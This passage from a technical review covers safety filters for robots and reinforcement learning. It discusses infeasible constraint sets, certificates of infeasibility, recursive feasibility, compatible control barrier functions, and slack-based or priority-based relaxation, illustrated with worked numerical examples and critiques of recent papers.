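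The method needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs (QPs) than most of the alternatives. For a simulated two-legged runner, a million evaluation steps took 57 seconds, compared with 180 to 254 seconds for four other methods. All eight tasks have convex constraints, so the tests do not show how well the method handles nonconvex sets. The evaluation also kept a projection step to correct any remaining invalid actions. That step might not be available for a disconnected set or a black-box constraint.

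### Two hundred candidates and a default

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) applies sampling to a constraint given as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the wine bottle. A vision-language model encodes the sentence together with camera images and the robot arm's position. A safety critic then scores actions with up to seven dimensions. The filter also has a *safety actor*, a second policy trained only to maximise the critic's value.

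When the proposed action fails, the filter draws up to 200 candidates, half by adding random noise to the proposal and half from the safety actor. The filter then executes the passing candidate nearest to the proposal. The noisy copies provide small corrections, while the actor can produce a completely different movement. For two tasks that involved avoiding objects, the filter used only the 100 noisy copies, so a failed search meant only that no tested action near the proposal passed.

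If every candidate fails, the filter executes the safety actor's average action, whether or not that action passes. It is therefore not guaranteed to be safe.

In 50 simulated scenes per task, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes when the arm moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a table. Task success fell from 100% to 40% for the block and from 62% to 6% for the table. Poor vision explains only part of the remaining collisions, because 46% of block episodes and 48% of table episodes still ended in one when the critic received exact object positions. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

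Tabbara and colleagues also tested executing the safety actor's output directly, without looking for a nearby action. Direct execution produced fewer collisions in three of four comparisons, which covered two avoidance tasks with and without exact positions. The differences ranged from one to seven episodes out of 50, too few to rank the methods. Sampling usually preserved task success better, particularly when the arm stacked three blocks using camera images, where it succeeded in 52% of episodes compared with 33% for direct execution.

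Sampling also made the filter too slow for a real robot. Each correction took about 220 milliseconds, but the arm needed a new command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused until each correction was ready. Executing the safety actor directly took 43 milliseconds, almost all of it for encoding the images and text. Much of the extra delay may be avoidable, because the critic evaluates an action in less than half a millisecond and a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates together. A network can also be trained to output the correction directly, as in *FAITH* (2026), which does this because numerical projection requires a lot of computation when actions have many dimensions.

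Sampling can also be designed to keep the system safe when it fails to find a safe option that exists. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that stores a sequence of safe actions. Before executing a proposed action, the filter samples sequences that could follow it. If one is safe, the filter executes the proposed action and stores that sequence. If it finds none, it executes the next action of the old sequence. Missing a safe sequence therefore leads to an unnecessary intervention rather than an untested action, provided that the stored sequence is still safe.

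## Checking that a safe action exists and designing constraints so that one does

A failed random search leaves open whether any safe action exists. With linear constraints, a layer can settle the question by solving a linear program, which is like a QP but with a linear cost. Each constraint gets a slack variable sᵢ, the amount by which the action may exceed it, and the layer has to

minimise s₁ + … + s_K subject to gᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ + sᵢ, sᵢ ≥ 0 and the actuator limits.

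The actuator limits have no slack because the motors cannot exceed them. The program always has a solution because large enough slacks permit any action within those limits. If the smallest total slack is zero, the action that achieves it is safe, and if it is positive, no safe action exists. For the robot with C1 (a₁ ≤ 0.2) and C3 (a₁ ≥ 0.6), the smallest total is 0.4. Every forward speed from 0.2 to 0.6 gives this total, so the program measures the conflict but does not determine which action to take.

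A variant uses one slack t for all the constraints and lets it be negative. Yang and He (2026) call −t the joint-feasibility margin in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*. It is the most room that a single action can leave in every constraint at once. For C1 and C3 the margin is −0.2, because the best compromise, a₁ = 0.4, violates each constraint by 0.2. For C1 and C2 it is 1.2, because the robot can reverse at full speed. The constraint vectors should have unit length, or the margin will depend on the units chosen.

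A QP solver can also fail for numerical reasons or run out of time, so its failure alone is weak evidence that the constraints conflict. Yang and He counted a problem as infeasible only when the solver's status and a separately computed margin agreed.

### Finding the constraints in conflict

Written in the standard form, C1 is a₁ ≤ 0.2 and C3 is −a₁ ≤ −0.6. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.4, which is false whatever the action, so no action satisfies both. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees a proof of this kind for every conflict. The constraints gᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ have no common solution exactly when there are nonnegative weights yᵢ such that

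y₁g₁ + … + y_Kg_K = 0 and y₁b₁ + … + y_Kb_K < 0.

These weights are a *certificate* of infeasibility. Anyone can check them by multiplying and adding, without trusting the solver. Finding them takes no extra work, because they are the linear program's multipliers, and most solvers return those with the solution.

The constraints with nonzero weights are the ones in conflict. If C2 and the motor limits also apply, their weights are zero, so loosening C2 would not remove the conflict. If C3 instead required a forward speed of at least 1.2 and C1 did not apply, the certificate would combine C3 with the motor limit a₁ ≤ 1 and give 0 ≤ −0.2.

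When constraints on an n-dimensional action conflict, some set of at most n + 1 of them also conflicts. For a humanoid with 17 joints and 200 constraints, an engineer can therefore narrow a conflict to at most 18 constraints. A solver may return weights that mix several conflicts, and resolving one may leave another, so the engineer has to rerun the test after each change.

When a safe set has several pieces, proving that no safe action exists requires an infeasibility certificate for each piece. If a traffic rule limited the vehicle's steering command to between −0.2 and 0.4, one certificate would rule out passing on the left (u ≤ −0.3) and another would rule out passing on the right (u ≥ 0.5). A mixed-integer solver does the equivalent when it finds every branch infeasible.

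### Why the safe action set can be empty

Chen and colleagues distinguish three causes of infeasibility in humanoid robots. One is physically unavoidable harm, which rewriting the constraints cannot prevent, as when an obstacle moves towards the base of a robot that other obstacles already hold in place.

In other cases, a safe action exists but the constraints exclude it, as with the wrist between two shelves. If v is the wrist's upward speed and η is the minimum speed of retreat, the lower shelf requires v ≥ η and the upper shelf requires −v ≥ η. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2η. The certificate correctly identifies the two shelves as the source of the conflict, but it does not prove that a collision is unavoidable.

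The third cause is a limb that cannot move fast enough. A hand's top speed depends on the joint angles, so an extended arm can move its hand faster than a bent one. Suppose η is 0.5 metres per second but a bent arm can withdraw its hand at only 0.3. Even a single safety constraint then conflicts with the joint speed limits. Lowering η for the whole body would remove the conflict but make the robot respond too weakly to obstacles elsewhere.

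Actuator limits and model errors can both cause conflicts in any machine. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightens each barrier condition by a margin that covers the error of a learned model, and warns that the tightened conditions may be infeasible if the model is poor. Suppose a robot's forward speed must lie between 0 and 0.2, and each limit needs a margin of 0.15. The speed must then be at least 0.15 and at most 0.05, which is impossible, even though 0.1 satisfies both original limits. A conflict can also go unnoticed if a poor model makes an unsafe action look safe.

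Repeating the test with one element changed helps to separate these causes. If a solution appears when the model-error margins are set to zero, the margins caused the conflict. For the wrist, a solution appears when η is zero, because sliding parallel to the shelves then satisfies both constraints. If a solution appears only when the actuator limits are removed, the constraints require more than the machine can do at that moment. Acting earlier might have prevented this, but a single-step test cannot show whether it would have.

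### A state that is already lost

A robot moving along a line must not pass position 1. It is at position 0.6, moving toward the limit at speed 1, and can brake at a rate of at most 1. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, which is 0.5 here, so the robot would stop at 1.1. At 0.6 it has not yet broken any constraint, but no sequence of actions can keep it within the limit.

A layer that constrains only the next position can intervene too late to prevent a violation. Suppose the position must not exceed 1, the system is moving towards that limit at a speed of 1, and the layer acts every 0.1 seconds. The acceleration can range from −1 to 1. At 0.6, every possible acceleration leads to a next position between 0.695 and 0.705, so the layer permits them all. If the policy holds its speed, the layer also permits every acceleration at 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.9 it rules out speeding up. At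 1.0 the safe action set is empty, because keeping the next position within the limit would require braking at a rate of at least 20. To stop in time, the system had to start braking fully by 0.5, five steps earlier.

This layer lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that a safe action now always leaves a safe action at the next step. The layer would have this property if it constrained the robot's stopping point, x + v²/2 ≤ 1, instead of its position x. Full braking leaves the stopping point unchanged, so a robot that satisfies the constraint can always keep satisfying it.

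The same quantity gives a control barrier function. Let h = 1 − x − v²/2 for a robot moving forward. Then dh/dt = −v(1 + a), and with α(h) = ch the barrier condition is

v(1 + a) ≤ ch.

Full braking, a = −1, makes the left side zero, so a solution exists whenever h is not negative. At speed 1 with c = 10, the layer starts to require braking at position 0.4, slightly before the last possible moment. A smaller c makes it brake earlier and more gently.

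The *maximal controlled-invariant safe set* is the largest set of safe states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set. Here it contains the states in which the robot can still stop in time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy that chooses actions from the current state alone can guarantee staying safe forever if it starts outside this set. The paper's guarantee of safe learning therefore assumes that every training episode starts inside the set. *FAITH* handles starting states inside and outside the set, and maximises reward subject to safety only from those where staying safe is possible.

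Computing this set is the main difficulty for most systems. A predictive safety filter, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as an alternative to one-step barrier conditions, plans several steps ahead from each state. Many such filters require the plan to end in a known safe set and keep the plan's remaining steps as a backup.

### How quickly the margin can disappear

A large margin now does not guarantee a positive margin at the next step. In an example by Yang and He, a drone must stay within 500 metres of two fixed radio stations that are 200 metres apart. The drone is about 450 metres from both and flying away at 20.45 metres per second. Its acceleration can be at most 2 m/s² along each axis, and the layer acts every half second. The current margin is large, at 12 m/s², but it falls to −0.19 m/s² after the drone takes the action that the QP returns.

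In the new state, the drone can still satisfy either station's constraint alone by accelerating diagonally towards that station, which gives up to about 2.4 m/s² in the station's direction. But the sideways part of that acceleration takes the drone away from the other station. Only about 1.95 m/s² is available towards both stations at once, and the constraints require about 2.14 m/s². The certificate gives the two constraints almost equal weights.

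Yang and He's controller therefore predicts the next margin for nine candidate actions, spaced evenly between the QP's solution and the action with the largest current margin. It picks the candidate closest to the QP's solution whose predicted margin reaches a threshold. If none does, it picks the one with the largest predicted margin. In the example, it picks the candidate three eighths of the way from the QP's solution to the other endpoint and keeps a margin of 1.46.

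In a larger simulation, four drones had to stay connected to two fixed stations while one drone flew to a ship. With the ship near the limit of their range, the ordinary QP became infeasible in all 20 runs, after 32 or 32.5 seconds. The new controller first intervened at 30.5 or 31 seconds and completed all 20 runs. With the ship closer, both controllers always succeeded and the new one never changed an action.

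The 20 starting states were all within 2 metres and 0.2 metres per second of a common state along each axis, so the runs amount to one scenario with small variations. The threshold was 1 m/s² in the first example and 14 in the second, so a builder would have to tune it for each task. Looking one step ahead does not guarantee that a safe action will exist two steps ahead.

### Barrier functions that are compatible by design

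Several CBFs are *compatible* in a state if one permitted action satisfies all their conditions. A function can be a valid CBF by itself and still be incompatible with another. *SafeSpace* connects compatibility to recursive feasibility. If the CBFs are compatible in every state of their combined safe set, some controller can keep the system in that set, and the next correction problem will also have a solution there.

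In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) prove compatibility for a system with m inputs and m outputs, where each output is a quantity computed from the state, such as height, and must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The theorem requires the outputs to have a *vector relative degree*. Checking this involves differentiating each output with respect to time until an input appears. The matrix B that relates the inputs to these derivatives must be invertible, so that the inputs can set every derivative independently.

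For output yᵢ, the two barrier conditions then require a number that depends on the inputs to lie between −α(yᵢ − lower limit) and α(upper limit − yᵢ), where α is a positive constant. This interval is never empty because its width is α times the distance between the limits. Since B is invertible, some action puts all m numbers in their intervals at once. Farkas' lemma gives the same answer, because the constraint vectors cancel only if the upper and lower limits of each output have equal weights, and the weighted constraints then add up to a true inequality.

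The main restriction is that the system needs as many inputs as it has limited outputs. A drone moving in a vertical plane has two inputs, thrust and turning moment. Cohen and colleagues limit its height and tilt, which works as long as the tilt stays below 90°. They could not limit its horizontal and vertical position this way, so they applied the theorem to a point mass at the drone's position and made the drone follow the resulting accelerations. In simulation, the drone stayed inside a rectangular region even when its targets were near the corners. This version is safe only if the drone follows those accelerations closely enough.

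The theorem also assumes unlimited inputs. Suppose the braking robot is at position −1 with speed 2. It can just stop at 1, since it needs a distance of 2²/2 = 2. With the gains from the drone example, the barrier condition for the upper limit is a ≤ (1 − x) − 2v = −2, which requires twice the robot's maximum braking. By the theorem, some acceleration satisfies the condition, but the robot cannot brake that hard, even though it can stop in time. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues derive explicit feasibility inequalities and, if the actuator limits line up with the constrained directions, use linear programs to certify a region that respects those limits.

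### When state and input limits conflict

Treating an actuator limit as another barrier condition does not remove this problem. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, study a layer that corrects the rate at which the action changes, which lets it enforce limits on both the state and the action. Write v for this correction. If b₁·v ≥ c₁ and b₂·v ≥ c₂ each have a solution alone, they conflict only when b₁ and b₂ point in exactly opposite directions and

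c₁/‖b₁‖ + c₂/‖b₂‖ > 0.

Two vectors rarely point in exactly opposite directions when the action has many dimensions, but when it has only one, any two nonzero vectors point in either the same direction or opposite directions. In adaptive cruise control, the action is a single acceleration. As a car brakes behind a slower one, the distance constraint may require the braking to increase by at least 0.4 m/s² each second, while the acceleration limit lets it increase by at most 0.5. Both can be met, but if each constraint needs a margin of 0.1 to allow for model error, the increase must be at least 0.5 and at most 0.4, which is impossible. Kiss and colleagues point out that such margins can make a compatible pair of constraints incompatible, although they never make a single valid constraint of this kind infeasible.

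They include the braking distance in the distance barrier, which makes the layer brake earlier when the speed difference is large. They argue that this term also shrinks the region where the two constraints oppose each other, but the derivative they use has the wrong sign. When the car is closing on the one ahead, a higher speed always lowers this barrier, so the constraints oppose each other throughout that phase of braking, with or without the term.

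Delay has a similar effect to late braking. In one simulation, commands took 1.2 seconds to act, and a safety layer that ignored this delay broke both the distance and acceleration limits. A layer that used the state predicted for the end of the delay kept within both limits. When that layer assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, it broke the distance limit unless it also had a margin for prediction error.

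Combining the constraints into a single function avoids conflicts between separate constraints. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Zinage and Bakolas, 2025) combines limits on the state, limits on the action and a condition for reaching the target. It uses a soft minimum where all the conditions must hold and a soft maximum where one of several is enough. It subtracts a small correction from the soft maximum so that the combined set lies inside the true one, but this excludes some safe states.

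The resulting quadratic program (QP) is provably feasible if the merged function satisfies a barrier condition in every state. The difficulty is then finding such a function. The existence result assumes that a safe and stabilising controller exists, which is often what a builder needs to establish.

### Systems that can always stand still

Compatibility is easiest to guarantee when the machine can stop at once. If the action is a velocity and the surroundings do not move, zero velocity gives dh/dt = 0 for every barrier. This satisfies every barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), because −α(h) is zero or negative in a safe state. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (Vangasse, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that its QPs always have a solution.

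In their system, an operator drives a leading robot, and a chain of followers relays its signal to a fixed base. Each follower must keep the robot ahead of it in view. This constraint depends on the motion of both robots, so each is allowed half of the permitted change. Zero velocity satisfies both halves, and the full constraint holds whenever both halves do.

The guarantee fails if standing still breaks a constraint. This happens with C3, which requires a minimum speed, and when a moving obstacle can reach a robot that stands still. The guarantee also doesn't cover the braking robot, whose action is an acceleration, because zero acceleration leaves it moving. That robot needs a barrier based on its stopping distance.

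A feasible QP can also leave a system stuck. In work by Vangasse and colleagues, the follower robots had no task of their own, so standing still was their best action as long as the leader remained in view. With only the strict constraints, the leader stopped at the edge of the first follower's view in all 40 runs. They added a second, relaxed constraint that moves each follower forward before the robot ahead reaches the edge of that follower's view. The strict constraints do not change, so the proof still holds.

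With this addition, the leader reached its goal. In a simulation that matched the assumed velocity model, the chain stayed connected in every run through a tunnel. Among scattered obstacles, a robot left the field of view by up to 18 millimetres, which the paper attributes to the 0.2-second time step and the simulated sensor's limited resolution. With realistic quadrotor dynamics, the largest excursion was 78 millimetres, against a viewing range of 2 metres. The quadrotors did not follow their velocity commands exactly, so they could not always stop when the QP assumed they would.

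### How far the methods scale

Testing one state is practical even with hundreds of constraints, since it takes one linear program. Certifying a region is much harder because it contains infinitely many states, and checking only its corners is not enough. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give an example with a state x between 0 and 3 and an action u between 0 and 10:

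(x − 4)²u ≤ 10 − x and u ≥ x.

At x = 0, u = 0.5 satisfies both constraints, and at x = 3, u = 3 satisfies both. At x = 1.5, no u satisfies both, because u would have to be at most 1.36 and at least 1.5.

The paper gives conditions under which checking the corners is enough. One method uses a linear program to search for a single action that satisfies the constraints at every corner. If the margin by which this action satisfies each constraint is a concave function of the state, the action is safe throughout the region. If no single action works, a second method takes a safe action at each corner and averages them, using the same weights that express the current state as an average of the corners. This method applies, for example, to linear systems with linear barriers, because an action's effect there does not depend on the state. Both checks run once, before the system operates. The conditions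 are sufficient but not necessary, so a region that fails the checks may still be safe.

For p constraints, N corners and m action dimensions, the first method solves a problem with m + 1 variables and about pN constraints. That is small for a given list of corners, but a box in a 20-dimensional state space has over a million corners. The alternatives also scale poorly. Grid methods need exponentially more points as the dimension grows, and sum-of-squares methods, which prove that polynomials are never negative, take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier method for combining barriers took over 1,000 seconds on a problem with four dimensions and two constraints.

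They conclude that guaranteeing a solution in every state is intractable for a humanoid in a cluttered space. Their examples support this better for moving obstacles than for static ones. Their model controls the humanoid's joint velocities directly, so ordinary barrier conditions would always let it stand still if it started safely among static obstacles. Their rule requires a body part to retreat at a fixed speed once it reaches the minimum distance, which rules out standing still at that point. Some of the conflicts therefore come from the choice of rule. Barrier conditions would avoid these conflicts by keeping the wrist out of the narrow gap between the shelves, but the robot then could not do tasks that require reaching into the gap.

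## Relaxing constraints when no action satisfies them all

When C1 and C3 conflict, the layer still has to send the robot some velocity. One option is to *relax* the constraints, which means accepting an action that breaks them by as little as possible. Each constraint gets a slack variable sᵢ, as in the feasibility test, but the cost now also includes the distance to the proposed action:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² + P(s) subject to gᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ + sᵢ, sᵢ ≥ 0 and the actuator limits.

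The penalty P(s) determines how much exceeding the limits worsens the objective. *PlaCo* (2025), a software framework for controlling robots with QPs, calls a constraint *soft* if it has such a slack variable and *hard* if it must hold exactly. It recommends softening only the constraints that need it, because every slack variable enlarges the optimization problem.

The actuator limits have to stay hard, as in the feasibility test. The standard form of the solver in *ElastiQP* (2026) relaxes every inequality, so anyone who uses it has to check the returned action against the actuator limits.

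Safety limits are different because a machine can physically exceed them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with car collisions, aircraft attitude and grid voltage. It recommends soft ones for preferences and for violations the system can recover from, such as a slight overspeed. But if two hard constraints conflict, the solver returns no action, however serious the limits are. A builder who keeps a safety constraint hard therefore needs either a proof that the hard constraints never conflict or a fallback for when they do.

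### Keeping the exact answer when a safe action exists

Relaxing the constraints should make no difference when a safe action exists. C1 and C2 can both hold, and the nearest safe action is (0.2, 0.3), with multipliers 0.2 and 0.5. If the layer uses the linear penalty P(s) = w(s₁ + s₂), setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to sᵢ to zero shows that λᵢ cannot exceed w and equals w whenever sᵢ is positive. When w is above 0.5, both multipliers are below w, so both slack variables are zero and the layer returns (0.2, 0.3). Such a penalty is *exact*, meaning that it changes the answer only when the constraints conflict.

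With w = 0.3, the multiplier of C2 stops at 0.3 instead of 0.5. The correction for C2 then removes less forward speed, and C1 would need a multiplier of 0.4 to remove the rest, which is also above the cap. Both multipliers end at 0.3, so the action is (0.9 − 0.6, 0.8 − 0.3) = (0.3, 0.5), which violates both constraints although a safe action exists. C1 is violated even though its original multiplier was below the cap, so too low a weight on one constraint can cause violations of another.

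A squared penalty, P(s) = (w/2)(s₁² + s₂²), gives λᵢ = wsᵢ instead. A constraint then affects the action only if the action violates it, so a binding constraint always ends up slightly violated. This gives the same result as one pass of the damped pseudo-inverse with gain 1, damping δ = 1/w and only the binding constraints in the matrix.

| Penalty | Executed action | Excess over C1 | Excess over C2 |
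|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = 1 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, w = 0.3 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Squared, w = 10 | (0.221, 0.327) | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Squared, w = 1,000 | (0.2002, 0.3003) | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

A layer with a squared penalty should therefore tighten its limits by the violation the penalty is expected to leave. A linear penalty leaves no violation when a safe action exists, provided its weight exceeds the largest multiplier in every such state. When one constraint binds and its vector has unit length, the multiplier equals the length of the correction, which can't exceed the size of the action box. Two constraints with nearly opposite vectors can have much larger multipliers. For example, if C2 is replaced with a limit that requires more forward speed the faster the robot moves left, a₁ ≥ 0.2 + 0.1a₂, the nearest safe action is (0.2, 0), only 1.06 from the proposal, but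 the multipliers are 8.7 and 8. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links infeasibility to multipliers that grow without bound. The weight is therefore most likely to be too low just before a conflict begins. A builder can record the multipliers during testing and set the weight well above the largest, although very large weights make the program harder to solve accurately.

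### Relaxing compared with leaving the action uncorrected

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ran an early test of slack with three simulated agents that had to reach their targets in two dimensions without colliding. Each agent chose its own acceleration, and a central layer corrected all six acceleration components together under six learned linear constraints. They compared a version without slack, which left the proposed actions uncorrected when its QP had no solution, with one that allowed slack with a linear penalty. They set the penalty weight to 1,000 by inspection because computing the largest multiplier exactly would have taken too long.

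With safe starting positions and no disturbances, both versions prevented every collision. The authors then made the task harder by either starting some episodes in unsafe positions or adding a random disturbance after every step. The QP without slack was infeasible at some point in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and in 56.7% with disturbances. The table gives averages over ten training runs of 8,000 episodes each, and over tests of 100 episodes after training.

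| Setting | Layer | Collisions in training | Share of the unconstrained number | Collisions in testing | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | None | 174,267 | 100% | 1,387 | −94 |
| Unsafe starts | Without slack | 27,210 | 15.6% | 137 | −84 |
| Unsafe starts | With slack | 3,977 | 2.3% | 53 | −136 |
| Disturbances | None | 194,844 | 100% | 1,500 | −92 |
| Disturbances | Without slack | 112,190 | 57.6% | 678 | −90 |
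| Disturbances | With slack | 3,899 | 2.0% | 41 | −87 |

The paper's table lists 59.57% for the layer without slack under disturbances, but the collision counts work out to 57.6%, which matches the 42.42% reduction reported in the text.

Slack clearly helped, but the study compared it with executing the uncorrected action, which is one of the worst responses to an infeasible problem. The study therefore does not show that relaxing constraints is better than braking or another fallback. Even with slack, about one collision occurred for every two training episodes under disturbances. Some of these collisions may have occurred because the published algorithm adds exploration noise after the correction, which can push a corrected action back over a limit.

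With unsafe starts, the layer with slack also earned a lower reward than no layer (−136 compared with −94), and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The paper's text overlooks this difference and reports similar rewards for all three methods in both settings. The reward was probably lower because agents that start too close together have to separate before they can approach their targets, and a weight of 1,000 makes separation far more important than following the policy.

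### Dividing a violation between conflicting constraints

When C1, C2 and C3 all apply, the forward speed must be at most 0.2 and at least 0.6. Every relaxation rule must split the 0.4 gap between C1 and C3, and the rules split it differently.

| Rule | Executed action | Excess over C1 | Shortfall from C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, equal weights above 0.6 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Least squared violation first, then distance | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
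| Strict priority to C1 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Strict priority to C3 | (0.6, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |

All four actions satisfy C2. With the linear penalty, the total violation is 0.4 at every forward speed between 0.2 and 0.6, so the layer chooses among these speeds by distance to the proposal. The policy can therefore change which limit the robot breaks. If it proposed (0.9, 0) instead of (0.9, 0.8), the layer would return (0.6, −0.1), and the robot would approach the wall at three times the speed C1 allows. If the layer first minimises the squared violation, the policy loses this influence because only one forward speed, 0.4, achieves the minimum.

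The result also depends on the units. If C3 is written in decimetres per second, as 10a₁ ≥ 6, its slack is ten times as large for the same shortfall, and its squared violation counts a hundred times as much. The forward speed with the least squared violation is then 0.596, so almost all of the violation falls on C1. Rescaling the constraint vectors to unit length again removes this dependence, but it treats going 0.1 metres per second too fast towards a wall and 0.1 too slow in front of a vehicle as equally bad. When the limits are on different quantities, such as a temperature and a pressure, there is no natural way to compare the sizes of their violations.

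Weights specify how much violation of one constraint is acceptable to reduce violation of another. If the squared excess over C1 has three times the weight of the squared shortfall from C3, the speed becomes 0.3. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, involves a judgement about the harm each violation would do. The people responsible for the machine should make this choice before it operates, because neither the solver nor the reward signal contains the necessary information.

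### Two-stage relaxation on a humanoid

Chen and colleagues tested relaxation on the humanoid whose safety rule can require the wrist to retreat from two shelves at once. They compared two methods, both of which penalise squared violations and keep the joint speed limits hard. The Relaxed Safe Set Algorithm (r-SSA) solves one QP that combines the distance to the proposed action with the violations. The Projected Safe Set Algorithm (p-SSA) works in two stages:

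1. it finds the slack values with the smallest sum of squares, ignoring the proposed action;
2. it fixes those slack values and finds the nearest action to the proposal that satisfies the relaxed constraints.

The second stage always has a solution because the action found in the first stage satisfies the same constraints.

p-SSA and r-SSA behave differently when the wrist is between the shelves. Suppose the layer controls the wrist's upward speed v directly, the required retreat speed is 0.5 metres per second, and the policy proposes v₀. The sum of the squared violations is smallest at v = 0, so p-SSA stops all vertical motion. It leaves motion parallel to the shelves unchanged, so the arm can slide out if the policy proposes that. With the weight of 10 used in the main tests, r-SSA returns v = v₀/11, so a proposal of 0.5 metres per second still moves the wrist towards a shelf at about 0.05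 metres per second.

If the first stage minimised the plain sum of the slack values instead of the sum of their squares, many solutions could tie, and the solver would pick one arbitrarily. For the robot on the floor, it might assign the whole 0.4 to C1, and the second stage could not change that. A layer that uses the plain sum should therefore fix only the total in the second stage, not the individual values.

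The main tests used eight simulated tasks in which the robot moved its wrists, and in some tasks its base, to a series of goals among 5 to 50 static or moving spheres. The robot had 17 or 20 controlled joints and 19 collision bodies, which gave up to 950 pairs of a body and an obstacle, plus 29 pairs of robot bodies that could collide with each other. A pair's constraint applied only when the two were closer than 5 centimetres, or 1 centimetre if both were parts of the robot. Each method ran for 2,000 steps per task. A third layer used no slack and executed the uncorrected action when its QP was infeasible.

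The paper measures tracking accuracy, the share of steps with a feasible QP, and two safety scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The constraint score averages exp(−s²/0.2) over the infeasible steps, where s is the total violation of the constraints on the action. A robot that stands still beside one obstacle is 0.5 short of its required retreat speed and would score 0.29. The margin score averages exp(−x²/0.0002) over all pairs that are too close, where x is the missing distance in metres. A pair 1 centimetre too close scores 0.61, and one 3 centimetres too close scores 0.01. Both scores measure the severity of violations but not their frequency, so a layer with rare but deep violations can score worse than one with constant shallow ones.

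The layer without slack had a constraint score near zero. Both relaxation methods scored much higher, and p-SSA did better than r-SSA on both safety scores. r-SSA tracked its goals more accurately in many tasks, since its single cost function allows a trade-off between safety and tracking accuracy.

The feasibility rate is misleading in this comparison. In many tasks it was highest for the layer without slack, which was the least safe. Simulated obstacles could not stop the robot, so when that layer ignored a conflict, the limb swung through the obstacle into empty space, where fewer constraints applied. The relaxed layers kept the limbs near the obstacles without hitting them, so their constraints conflicted more often. A fairer comparison would test the feasibility of each layer's constraints on the same recorded states.

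Chen and colleagues also ran r-SSA with 54 weights between 1 and 900,000. Low weights gave accurate tracking but large violations. Higher weights reduced the violations, but in some tasks tracking kept getting worse after the constraint score stopped improving. The best weight differed between tasks, while p-SSA matched the best compromise in each task without tuning. In exact arithmetic, the one-stage action approaches the two-stage action as the weight grows, so the remaining differences at very high weights probably come from solver error or from small differences that accumulate over 2,000 steps.

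The paper's description of p-SSA as tuning-free applies only to the balance between safety and task. The first stage still weighs the constraints against one another, and all had equal weight in the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to high-torque links or to constraints close to violation, but leave this to future work. A shortfall in retreat speed is only a rough measure of harm, because it counts the same near a cushion as near a person's head. The learned filter in *FAITH* is instead meant to reduce the harm itself where staying safe is impossible.

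In a demonstration on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, an operator wearing a headset steered both arms inside a cabinet with a narrow opening and deliberately made risky movements. The layer had to relax some constraints but still prevented collisions. The paper gives no collision counts for this demonstration. It also acknowledges that once the layer relaxes a constraint, nothing limits the size of the violation, so the original safety guarantee no longer applies.

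### Ranking the constraints

Strict priorities remove the need for an exchange rate. Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints*, define a solution for two priority levels. It must first minimise the violation of the high-priority constraints, then, among the actions that achieve this minimum, the violation of the low-priority constraints, and only then the original cost. If C1 ranks above C3, the forward speed is 0.2 whatever the policy proposes.

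With a squared penalty, weights can only approximate this. If C1 has 10 times the weight of C3, the speed with the least weighted violation is 0.236, and with 100 times the weight it is 0.204. Basso and Pettersen (2020) point out in *Task-Priority Control of Redundant Robotic Systems* that such penalties lead to compromises that satisfy none of the conflicting tasks. The two-stage speed of 0.4, for example, breaks both C1 and C3.

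A linear penalty can give C1 exact priority, but for the proposal (0.9, 0.8), C1's weight must exceed C3's by at least 0.2. Together, several low-priority constraints can still outweigh C1. If C1 has a weight of 4 and five constraints like C3 have a weight of 1 each, the robot drives at the wall at 0.6. Builders therefore often set the weights far apart. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) sorts traffic rules into four tiers with weights orders of magnitude apart, and gives each tier one shared slack variable per planning step. A plan then needs only 120 slack variables, so the car can replan ten times a second.

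Sharing a slack variable also keeps the penalties within a tier from adding up, because only the largest violation counts. But once one constraint in a tier needs a slack of 0.3, the plan can violate all the others in that tier by up to 0.3 without further penalty. Collision avoidance is in the top tier but is still soft, and the car did not always comply with the safety rules. The limits on speed, steering and acceleration stay hard.

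Basso and Pettersen instead solve one QP for each priority level, and each new QP must not worsen what the earlier ones achieved. They demonstrate this in simulation on a jointed underwater vehicle. In a safety layer, their condition can be stricter than necessary because it also preserves the margin by which an action satisfies a constraint. Suppose the policy proposes driving backwards at 0.1, which satisfies C1. The QP for C1 leaves the proposal unchanged, and the next QP must then keep the forward speed at −0.1 or below. C1 itself allows a forward speed of 0.2, which is closer to the minimum that C3 requires. Carrying forward only the original constraint and its smallest slack avoids this extra restriction.

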